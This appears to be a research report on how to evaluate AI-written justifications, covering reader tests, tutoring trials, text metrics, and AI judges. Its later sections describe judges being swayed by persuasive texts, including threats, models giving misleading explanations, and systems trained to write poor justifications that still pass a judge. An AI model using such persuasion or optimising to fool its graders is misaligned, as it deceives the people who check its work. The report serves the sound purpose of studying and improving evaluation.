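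**Predicting what would change the answer.** The evaluator should include equal numbers of changes that matter and changes that don't, so that a reader who always expects a difference gets only half of them right. With three options for each of the two changes in the table, a guesser gets both right one time in nine. A reader who knows only the answer can still reason that less tilt means a smaller effect. A harder question is how long the day lasts at the equator in June. It lasts twelve hours, because half of the equator is always in sunlight, and a reader needs the middle link of the explanation to see this.

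**Finding a planted gap.** The evaluator removes a step from some of the justifications and asks readers whether anything is missing. The others must be complete, or a reader can score well by always reporting a gap. The evaluator can then compare the share of gaps found with the share of false alarms, using the same measure of discriminability as for right and wrong answers. Readers should also supply the missing step. Prior knowledge can make gaps harder to find, since experts tend to fill them in without noticing.

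All four tests need a comparison group that sees the answer without the justification. Otherwise the scores include whatever readers knew beforehand. Readers should also take the tests without AI help, as in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In its third experiment, one group worked on five reading problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar and then did three more without it. The paper's earlier experiments found that AI help with maths lowered people's performance once it was removed.

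### What readers learned from AI explanations

Results depend heavily on how much the test question differs from the one the reader saw explained. In May and June 2025, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025) ran a randomised trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Pupils who got a maths question wrong on Eedi's learning platform received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, an AI model tuned for teaching, whose messages a human tutor checked and could rewrite. Pupils then retried the same question and later moved on to the next topic.

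| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Tutoring beat the hints by 26 to 28 points on the repeated question but by only 5 to 10 points on the next topic. Pupils who have just talked through a question can often get it right by remembering the conversation, so the next-topic results in the last column are better evidence of understanding. The AI's 5.5-point lead over the human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points.

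A tutoring chat is also very different from a justification that someone only reads. The experiment by Asher and colleagues comes closer to testing such justifications. They recruited 400 adults who had failed a screening question about a fence along a river and gave them three practice problems about other fences. After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also saw an explanation of why it was right, and a third saw that explanation with an AI-written account of their own mistake. The fourth group chatted with an AI tutor that asked leading questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies. Everyone then solved five new problems.

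The groups that received explanations rated the feedback as more helpful than the equation-only group did, by 0.45 standard deviations, but they did not score significantly higher on any of the new problems. A calculation from the published statistics puts the two groups that only read explanations about 4 points above the equation-only group on the three problems most like the practice, with a rough 95% interval from −5 to 13. The experiment therefore can't rule out a useful benefit, but it gives no good evidence of one. The AI's accounts of individual mistakes made no detectable difference either.

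The group with the AI tutor scored 9 points higher on those three problems than the groups that read explanations (p = 0.048), but did no better on the other two. It practiced for 13.3 minutes, compared with about 7 for the others. No comparison group spent the extra time on more practice problems, so the gain could come from the time as well as from the tutor's questions.

The same experiment shows why a before-and-after comparison is not enough. Scores on problems like the screening question rose from 15% to 64% of the available points, although the practice didn't cover that kind of fence, and the rise was similar in all four groups. Asher and colleagues had selected people because they got the screening question wrong, and some of them would have done better on a second try anyway. An evaluator with only one group could easily have credited the explanations with a 49-point gain.

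*Practice Less, Explain More* (2026) comes closest to the planted-gap test. Ninety-two learners practised calculus for an hour. Some wrote explanations in their own words and got feedback from an AI model, some chose explanations from a menu, and some gave none. The groups did about equally well overall on the final test. Some of its problems did not give enough information to solve, and the correct response was to say so. On these, the learners who had written explanations during practice explained their answers better than those who had given none, by 11.9 points (p = 0.030). Their advantage in choosing the right option was not significant. They had spent an hour practising the skill that the raters were scoring, so they may have become better at writing explanations without understanding the calculus any better.

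Explanations that look good can also fail to teach. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), AI judges rated AI-written explanations of a strategy highly, but people learned the strategy no better from them than by working it out alone. Short explanations by experts did help learners who had started out well, but this finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis.

### Whether an explanation carries over to another model

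If a text conveys a reason, a second reader who follows it should reach the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (*Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, January 2026) tested this with AI models as the readers. They used one model to remove any statement of the final answer from another model's written reasoning, then gave the rest to several models in place of their own reasoning. On 100 problems that required calculating a medical value from a patient's notes, the models agreed with one another 25% of the time without shared reasoning and up to 66% with it.

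Accuracy rose much less than agreement. The five models averaged 29% correct with no reasoning and between 23% and 40% with shared reasoning, depending on its source. Two models can't both be right more often than either one is, so at least 26 of the 66 percentage points of agreement must have been on wrong answers. The reasoning clearly influenced the models, but it often led them to the same mistake. Reasoning from one of the weaker models even made stronger models less accurate.

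Pal and colleagues also asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate reasoning from four sources. Reasoning that produced more agreement among the models tended to get higher ratings, though four sources are too few to establish a pattern. The participants didn't use the reasoning to solve anything, mostly because they lacked the medical expertise. A justification that reads well but leads everyone to the same wrong number would do well on both agreement and ratings, which is why the tests above score answers to new questions against a correct key.

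### Predicting the system instead of the subject

Some researchers test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do, a property called simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this test. In forward simulation, the person sees a question and an explanation and predicts the system's answer. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the question, the answer and the explanation, and predicts the system's answer to a changed question.

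Testing simulatability resembles testing whether readers know what would change the answer, but simulatability is scored against the system's answers rather than the correct ones. For example, if a system attributes changes in day length to Earth's distance from the sun, a reader could correctly predict its answer that a perfectly circular orbit would stop day length from varying. She would get full marks for simulatability but none for understanding day length. Simulatability is therefore closer to a measure of faithfulness than of understanding.

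Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. When people also saw GPT-4's explanation of its answer to the original question, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the altered question.

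Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got clearer gains, but with AI models making the predictions. They tested the explanations of 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

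The gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the new case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car drive on into four men by citing a principle against active intervention, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men with the four women in the other lane. The gain may depend on the task, since *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that untrained models' explanations did not help predicting models in a different set of cases.

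### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics now has answers that nobody seriously doubts, though hardly anyone can say why they are right. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude, the company's AI model, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

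Alpöge would not yet pass the restating test. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that he chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. In a footnote, he conceded that he was not yet expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The article points out that proving and explaining used to go together, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it. Lean can now check a proof without anyone following it. In Hempel's terms, this gives very strong grounds for believing the result but does not explain it.

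In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. Soon afterwards, Gamburd (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that nobody had publicly claimed to have read it in full. By contrast, Tristan Buckmaster, who had worked on a related result with Alpöge and some AI help, explained the main ideas of that result to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call. Gamburd's essay is a polemic, but the phone call is a good informal test of understanding because one expert restated the reason without the text and another could follow him.

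Many mathematicians want to know more than whether a result is true. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) grants that knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true would be useful, but argues that much of the interest lies in techniques that could apply to other problems, which a proof nobody can understand doesn't provide. In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), Klowden and Tao warn of "odorless" proofs that resemble good writing and pass formal checks but give little insight. Publishing the Lean code doesn't solve the problem. *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), which presents a theorem that an AI system proved on its own, notes that turning Lean into a readable paper is hard because Lean is written for a checker, not a reader.

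Mathematicians' suggestions for digesting such proofs are much like the tests for pupils. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026) proposes judging a principle drawn from an AI-assisted proof by what it explains, which assumptions it needs, and what it makes possible next. Knowing which assumptions a theorem needs takes the same skill as knowing that the tilt matters and the shape of the orbit doesn't. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) adds that expert readers test a proof's claims on examples and look for methods they can reuse, while novices tend to stay with the abstract argument. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a contributor suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest hint from which experts could reconstruct it. Evaluators could also use this informal measure to compare justifications, by testing how much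 of the text a given reader needs before she can complete the reason herself.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission to its 2027 conference to include a video in which an author explains the work. Its programme committee explains the requirement in *Explaining the New Policies*, saying that AI tools now let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and that such authors would probably be unable to explain their results or answer questions about them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the results, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. An author must appear on screen and give the talk themselves, although AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

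The video is a restating test, and it shares that test's main weakness. An author can rehearse a script that an AI model wrote, and viewers can't ask a recorded speaker a question such as "Where does the proof fail if you drop this assumption?" A live interview would be harder to fake but impractical for a conference that expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions. The requirement may still help authors who take it seriously. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), a case study of AI in mathematics, reports that one of its authors discovered a new mechanism behind one of the team's recent proofs while preparing a talk about it.

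## Using automatic metrics and AI judges in place of readers

Testing justifications on people is slow and expensive, so a developer who changes a system every week can't repeat the tests each time. Evaluators often have a formula or another AI model score the text instead. Each substitute measures something slightly different from whether a reader sees why the answer is correct, and the difference matters more for some substitutes than for others.

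### Similarity to a reference text

The oldest metrics compare a justification with one that a person wrote. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, scores the share of a text's words and short phrases that also appear in the reference. ROUGE, which comes from work on summaries, also looks at how much of the reference the text covers. One simple version of ROUGE is

score = 2 × shared words / (words in the justification + words in the reference)

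Suppose the reference for Mr. Harris's lawn is the textbook justification, "Clippings left on the ground decompose, and decomposing plants release nutrients that grass can use." The table shows scores for the vague and plain justifications from earlier, and for a false one that differs from the reference by one word.

| Justification | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False: the textbook sentence with "absorb" in place of "release" | 14 | 0.93 |
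| Vague: "A lawn needs nutrients over the long term, and its nutrients come from the ground." | 4 | 0.27 |
| Plain: "Cut grass rots where it falls, and what remains feeds the roots." | 3 | 0.22 |

The false text gets by far the highest score, and the vague text, which doesn't explain the answer, beats the plain one, which does.

Embedding metrics are designed to compare meanings. BERTScore represents each word by a list of numbers that depends on its context, pairs it with the closest word in the other text, and averages the similarities, so "rots" can earn credit for matching "decompose". BLEURT is a language model trained to predict human ratings. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, found that embedding metrics matched people's ratings of explanations more closely than BLEU and ROUGE did. *Chain of Explanation*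 (2022) found much the same for texts that explain why a social media post is implicitly hateful.

Even metrics that agree more closely with people can fail to measure whether an explanation is sufficient. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) compared BLEU and BERTScore with human votes on explanations of common-sense answers. Both metrics agreed well with people about grammar but clearly disagreed with them about whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. Sufficiency is the quality closest to a "good" rating on the four-point scale. *Explainable Public Health Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (2024) also notes that automatic metrics generally correlate poorly with human ratings of explanations.

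A reference text also doesn't reflect the answer the system gave. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that when a system answers wrongly, it gets a higher BLEU score for explaining the right answer than for explaining its own. If the right answer is grass, for example, a system that answers "mushroom" would score higher by arguing for grass.

Other metrics need no reference because they count features of the justification itself. *From "Thinking" to "Justifying"* (2026) scores explanations in law, medicine and finance with six simple rules. One gives full marks if the answer appears in both the first and the last 200 characters, and another counts terms from a specialist word list. The rules check structure, not correctness, and are meant to make texts easier for experts to review. Counting terms would be a poor way to measure explanation, because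 jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying without adding a reason.

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether an explanation shows why an answer is correct, because one of its seven metrics is for cause and effect. But the paper tests the metrics without large-scale human ratings, so it's not yet clear that a higher score means a better explanation.

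### Checking that the text supports the answer

An entailment model estimates the probability that one passage follows from another. An evaluator can use it to check whether a statement of the answer, such as "The answer is grass", follows from the justification, without needing a reference text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses such a check alongside human judgement, in which 12 people ranked 120 explanations on five criteria, including helpfulness and coverage of important evidence.

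Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, calculated entailment scores for several kinds of text accompanying answers to 180 questions about images. Plain justifications averaged 0.70, reasoning borrowed from a different question 0.03, and generic texts that never mentioned the answer 0.002. Fluency was a much worse guide to whether a text supported the answer, since the generic texts were the most fluent by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the wording is.

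The entailment score measures how strongly a text argues for its answer, not whether its steps are true. It can therefore detect texts that don't support their answer, but a text can also score well while arguing for a wrong one, and 96 of the 180 answers were wrong. Circular texts pass too, since the answer follows from any text that already contains it, such as "Clippings provide needed nutrients because leaving them there gives the lawn nutrients that it needs."

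### What a justification adds beyond the answer

Hase and colleagues tried to separate an explanation's content from the answer it gives away. They trained a small language model, T5, to predict another system's answers. It made each prediction from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it "leaks" the answer. Within each group, leaking and non-leaking, the effect of the explanations is

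effect = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

and the leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is the plain average of the two effects. In this invented example, 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer.

| Group | Explanations | Correct from the question alone | Correct from both | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 54 (60%) | 81 (90%) | +30 points |
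| Not leaking | 10 | 6 (60%) | 5 (50%) | −10 points |

The explanations seem to raise accuracy by 26 points when the score isn't adjusted for whether they give away the answer. The leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score is only +10 points, because the explanations that don't give away the answer make predictions worse.

Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They don't treat leaking as a fault, and a justification that shows why grass is a producer will naturally let a reader guess "grass". But at 97%, half of the LAS score depends on the 3% of explanations that don't leak, so a few of them can change it a lot. Like other measures of simulatability, LAS is scored against the system's own answers, not the correct ones.

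*REV* (2022) addresses restated answers more directly by estimating how much new information a text supplies in support of the answer. A vacuous text that repeats the answer should therefore score low. A measure based on accuracy can't distinguish such a text from a real reason, because a model can predict the answer from either. The normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues used in 2026 avoids leakage because models predict the answer to a changed case, and the explanation doesn't state that answer.

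All of these measures depend on the predicting model's prior knowledge. A current model can answer nearly every school science question without help, so even an excellent justification would barely raise its accuracy. Evaluators need a weaker model or harder questions, and then have to show that the gaps in the model's knowledge roughly match the intended reader's.

### Fourteen AI judges

An AI judge needs no reference text or special training, since the evaluator asks it in words for a rating. In October 2026, Cai and colleagues tested how justifications affect such judges. Fourteen models that can read images judged answers to questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. Six were closed models from Google and OpenAI, and eight were open, with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

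GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. Each judge saw the image, the question and the answer, but not the correct answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the text that came with them. The texts were:

- a plain justification of 80 to 100 words, which GPT-5.4 mini wrote to support the answer
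- the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had produced along with the answer
- a persuasive version of that reasoning, using one of 41 techniques such as compliments, threats and appeals to experts
- an empty text, which spoke of "key visual elements" without naming any
- a mismatched text, which was the reasoning for another question in the same field

The table gives the average rejection rates of the 14 judges. The last two columns are discriminability and criterion, calculated here from those averages with the formulas used for human readers.

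| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive version | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

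With a plain justification, judges accepted 87.4% of right answers and 70.3% of wrong ones. Compared with the bare answers, the criterion moved 0.38 towards acceptance, while d′ rose by less than 0.1. Cai and colleagues also calculated the changes for each judge. On average, the criterion moved by 0.39 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.50) and d′ rose by 0.04 (−0.16 to 0.26). The justifications made judges more willing to accept answers but did not clearly improve their ability to tell right from wrong. Readers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues also shifted towards acceptance when they saw explanations.

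This can badly distort a comparison between systems. Suppose a system answers 60% of questions correctly. At the average rates in the table, judges would accept 69% of its bare answers and 81% of its answers with plain justifications. Adding justifications would appear to improve the system by more than 11 points, even though it answered no more questions correctly.

The empty control text moved the judges slightly towards rejection, and the mismatched one made all 14 more likely to reject. Unlike many of the people at the copying machine, the judges were evidently responding to specific support for the answer, not just to the presence of a text. But a judge that passes both controls may still be easily misled. Nearly all of these judges passed, and most then accepted more wrong answers when given an ordinary justification.

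Three AI raters scored how much each of the 41 techniques relied on rhetoric, and the scores did not correlate with how much each technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats lowered rejection by 15.2 points, and a dense presentation of information lowered it by 14.4.

When a plausible text accompanied wrong answers that judges had called "definitely incorrect" without it, the judges accepted 36 to 39% of them, compared with 10% for the empty text. Knowing the subject gave judges only partial protection. They answered 93.2% of 70 easy questions correctly, but the share of deliberately wrong answers they rejected fell from 83.7% to about 77% when those answers came with persuasive arguments.

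The averages hide large differences between judges. When given a plain justification, InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, rejected 10.4% of wrong answers, down from 41.7%, while GPT-5.4 rejected 27.1%, down from 35.4%. Two judges rejected more wrong answers with the justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, but its criterion moved by about the same amount when the text was empty, so the content of the texts apparently had little effect on it. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 28.1% to 38.5% and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though plausible texts swayed it on a separate set of questions.

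These judges were also weak. They answered only 52.1% of the 180 questions correctly on average, and Cai and colleagues ran the closed models at their lowest reasoning settings. Stronger judges that reason for longer may be harder to mislead. But in another test where judges reasoned before giving a verdict, explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers.

Telling AI judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. The effect varied by judge. The conservative instruction added 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but subtracted one point for InternVL3.5-8B, so an instruction that works for one judge needs to be tested on each new one.

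### How judges and people respond to arguments

If AI judges found the same arguments convincing as people do, an evaluator could at least use them to predict human reactions. Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* with posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to play the poster and judge each reply.

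Agreement between the models and the posters ranged from a kappa of 0.079 to 0.178. The models were right about 54 to 59% of the replies, compared with 50% for guessing. Both posters and models favoured longer replies and replies with links. Replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post were more likely to persuade the poster (odds ratio 1.15), but the models were less likely to call them persuasive (0.91).

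This is a problem for judging justifications, because the vague text about Mr. Harris's lawn shares more words with its question than the textbook version does. However, the effects are small, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because each label records the reaction of one person, who may have ignored a good reply or already heard its argument. Changing someone's opinion about politics also differs from showing why grass is a producer.

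Automated measures of persuasion also agree only weakly with one another. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same 15 models and found an average rank correlation of 0.25 between the tests.

### What to ask the judge

The question an evaluator asks can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied AI-written explanations of refused requests, such as applications for public housing. In one case, a family had assets above the limit and owned a home it could live in, either of which made it ineligible. The explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again.

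The rules were exact, so Arunkumar could calculate whether changing the facts an explanation cited could reverse the decision. Three AI judges then rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5 on several questions. The table uses AUROC to show how well two of the ratings separated explanations whose cited facts could reverse the decision from those whose cited facts couldn't. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation from the first group gets a higher rating than one from the second, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5.

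| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC, "Are the reasons correct?" | AUROC, "Would acting on it work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges passed nearly everything. Most of the reasons were correct, so the judges were largely right, but the question did not test for the failure. Asking about the outcome revealed it, but only with the two better judges, and Arunkumar could identify those two only because the exact calculation was available.

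A rating of overall quality also did well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for GPT-6 Luna, but partly because Luna gave it right after answering the question about the outcome. When Luna rated a sample of 700 explanations with one question at a time, the AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while the AUROC for the outcome stayed about the same. Evaluators who ask for several ratings in one prompt should check whether the order of the questions affects the ratings.

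For a school question, instead of asking about the outcome, one can ask the judge whether a reader who relied only on the text would get a changed case right. For the vague lawn text, the judge would have to decide whether such a reader could tell what happens when Mr. Harris bags the clippings and takes them away. Nobody has yet shown that this question works as well for science as the outcome question does for benefit rules, where every case has a definite outcome.

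### Right answers with bad reasons

A judge that grades reasoning by whether the answer is correct will pass bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. To isolate this error, Sun and colleagues built the dataset for *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* from maths problems with correct solutions, damaging the reasoning while keeping the answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the solution with a circular argument. Nine models graded the results from 0 to 3, and a model counted as catching a flaw if it gave a score below 3.

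Claude Fable 5 caught 83.4% of the flawed solutions, the most of any model, and GPT-5 caught 51.6%, although every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. The models usually noticed circular arguments, but all did poorly at noticing missing steps. This is a serious problem for using an AI judge to tell "half" from "good" on the four-point scale.

The 195 participants did better than most of the models, solving 80.8% of the problems and catching 74.5% of the flaws. However, they worked only on grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on those. The participants were close to chance at noticing missing steps.

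In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution says he has 20 trucks because of a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and similar invented laws. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. The grade is partly understandable, since the solution does mention that 20 and its double add up to 60, but this only confirms the answer and doesn't show how to find it.

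To test how much the final answer affected verdicts, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted when acting as judges, and added 1 to each final answer without changing the reasoning. The models changed their verdicts in 50.5 to 87.3% of cases, although the reasoning had been just as flawed before. Judges that see the correct answer also tend to check the conclusion and not the reasoning. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, showing judges the correct answer raised error detection by 30 percentage points in solutions with wrong answers but not in those with right ones.

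Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, found the same weakness with real pupils. Their data were 20,964 answers from Eedi, the maths platform used in the tutoring trial, with the pupils' own explanations. One pupil worked out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and the answer must be negative because the numbers are. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same rule fails for (−5) − (−8).

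Only 343 of the pupils' answers (1.6%) were right for a flawed reason. A small model trained on the platform's data caught 57% of those in the test set, and Gemini 3 Flash caught 84%. But Gemini also wrongly flagged 6% of the sound explanations, which are far more common. Imran and Bulathwela put the ratio at about 4.3 false alarms for each genuine detection. That matches a class where nearly all the other answers are right and well reasoned. In their own data, 60% of answers were right and well reasoned, so the same rates give about 2.7 false alarms per detection. Either way, a teacher who followed up every flag would mostly question pupils who had reasoned correctly.

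Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by choosing questions on which common mistakes lead to wrong answers. Two question types accounted for 71% of the correct answers with flawed reasoning, because a common mistake gave the right number. If the question had been (−5) − (−8), the same mistake would have given the wrong one.

Evaluators can also give the judge more options than "sound" and "flawed". *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) adds a category for correct answers whose explanation is too short to judge, and gives the judge a mark scheme that describes the expected method. When a pupil writes very little, a judge with only two options has to either call the reasoning flawed without evidence or accept an explanation that shows no reasoning. The same problem arises with an explanation like "because it's a green plant".

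### Calibrating a judge

Calibrating a judge means measuring its errors on texts that people have already rated, so that its scores on new texts can be interpreted. The procedure has five steps.

1. **Collect human ratings.** At least two people who know the subject rate a sample of justifications without seeing the judge's ratings. The sample should include every system under comparison, with both right and wrong answers. It also needs enough poor justifications. If a judge passes 20% of poor justifications, about 100 of them will fix that rate to within 8 points either way. Strong models write few poor ones, so the evaluator may have to look for them among the answers of weaker models or plant faults deliberately. Planted faults are easier to collect, but they may not resemble the mistakes that models really make.

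2. **Add control texts.** An empty text and a mismatched one are worth including, but most judges will resist them. Harder controls are specific to the question. Besides the topical text used with readers, they include a plausible argument for a wrong answer and a good justification with one link missing. For questions with a numerical answer, the evaluator can also change only the final number. If the judge's rating of the reasoning changes too, it is partly rating the answer.

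3. **Run the judge with and without the justification.** The judge takes the reader's place in the accept-or-reject experiment, and it should not see the correct answer.

4. **Report errors on right and wrong answers separately.** Overall accuracy can hide a serious problem. Across the 14 judges, plausible texts lowered accuracy by less than two points, even though the judges rejected 12 to 14 points fewer wrong answers. For ratings of justifications, the evaluator needs two error rates for each kind of answer: the share of good justifications that the judge fails and the share of poor ones that it passes.

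5. **Correct the scores, then check again when anything changes.** Let H be the share of good justifications that the judge passes and F the share of poor ones that it passes. The share of a new batch that is really good is then approximately

good share = (judge's pass rate − F) / (H − F)

If a judge passes 90% of good justifications, 30% of poor ones, and 72% of a new batch, the estimated share of good justifications in that batch is (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 70%. If the judge passed 60% of poor justifications instead, the estimate would be only 40%. The correction also magnifies any error in the batch's pass rate. In the first example, an error of one point moves the estimate by 1.7 points. The formula also works for verdicts on answers. At the rates in the 14-judge benchmark, where judges accepted 87.4% of right answers and 70.3% of wrong ones, an error of one point in the acceptance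 rate would move the estimated share of right answers by almost 6 points.

The formula assumes that H and F are the same for the new batch as for the human-rated sample. F will rise if a system's poor justifications are more plausible. The evaluator should therefore estimate both rates separately for each system and repeat the human ratings when the system or the judge changes.

Adding more AI judges doesn't remove the need for human ratings, because judges that agree may share the same mistake. Chen and colleagues found that eight AI judges agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with human readers about whether a reply had changed the reader's mind.

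## What happens when systems are trained to give convincing justifications

Training a system on an AI judge's ratings makes the correction for the judge's errors unreliable. In the earlier example, the judge passed 90% of good justifications and 30% of poor ones, so a pass rate of 72% meant that 70% were good. Suppose a developer then rewards the system whenever the judge passes its text, and the system learns to write poor justifications that pass 60% of the time. The pass rate rises to 81%. The correction still uses the old error rates, so it estimates that 85% of the justifications are good, when the true share is still 70%.

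This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less accurate once people optimise for it. After a system is trained to get high ratings, a high rating reflects what the rater overlooks as well as the quality of the text.

### Learning justifications from answer labels

A system can pick up habits from its training signal even if it never receives a rating. In 2017, Sharp and colleagues trained a system on 2,500 eighth-grade questions with the correct option marked, without any examples of good justifications. The system learned to choose justifications in four steps.

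1. For each answer option, a search engine returned 50 candidate sentences.
2. A small neural network scored each sentence, using measures such as its length, its word overlap with the question and option, and its closeness to them in meaning.
3. The system kept the highest-scoring sentence as the justification for that option, and the sentence's score became the option's score.
4. The training program compared the correct option with each wrong one and adjusted the network if the correct option did not lead by at least 1.

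The size of the error to correct was

loss = max(0, 1 − score of the correct option + score of the wrong option)

If the best sentence for the correct option scores 1.2 and the best one for a wrong option scores 0.9, the loss is 0.7, and the adjustment raises the first score and lowers the second. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.9, the loss is 0 and nothing changes. After an adjustment, a different sentence may score highest for the same option. These switches became less frequent during training, and the system settled on a stable set of justifications.

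Sharp and colleagues expected that a sentence explaining an answer would also help the system pick that answer. They were partly right. The system answered 53.3% of the 800 test questions correctly, compared with 47% for a search engine using the same sentences. When they replaced the learned choice of sentence with the search engine's top result, accuracy fell to 48.7%. The learned choices also included more good justifications, as rated on the four-point scale.

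Training on answer labels rewards any sentence that separates right options from wrong ones, whether or not it explains anything. The network measured, among other things, the share of a sentence's words that appear in neither the question nor the option. A high share usually points to a wrong option, so the network could lower its loss by giving such sentences lower scores. This is why Sharp and colleagues found in their error analysis that the system preferred short texts with many words shared with the question and option. Once a topical sentence had put the correct option 1 point ahead, the loss was zero, and the system had no further incentive to find a sentence that stated the mechanism.

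### Accuracy and verifiability during training

Developers first train a base model to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good responses, and preference training teaches it to favour the preferred response from each pair it is shown. Zhu and colleagues measured error verifiability at each stage for two open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with three small AI models as judges. The table shows Tulu's results on grade-school maths. Of the wrong answers that the judges had accepted without a justification, the last column gives the share they rejected once they saw one.

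| Stage | Accuracy | Balanced score | Errors exposed by the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.4% | 0.737 | 70.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.854 | 71.7% |
| After preference training | 82.2% | 0.823 | 60.2% |
| Released model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 65.6% |

Accuracy rose by 0.56, the largest gain in the study. In Zhu and colleagues' tables, the balanced score rose between the base and released models in all eight comparisons (two models on four sets of questions), by 0.05 to 0.13, although they describe verifiability as stagnant. Nearly all of the gain came from right answers, where the judges' verdicts improved by 14 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the two groups of right answers. On wrong answers, the change ranged from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 3, so "stagnant" fairly describes how well the justifications exposed errors, but not the overall score.

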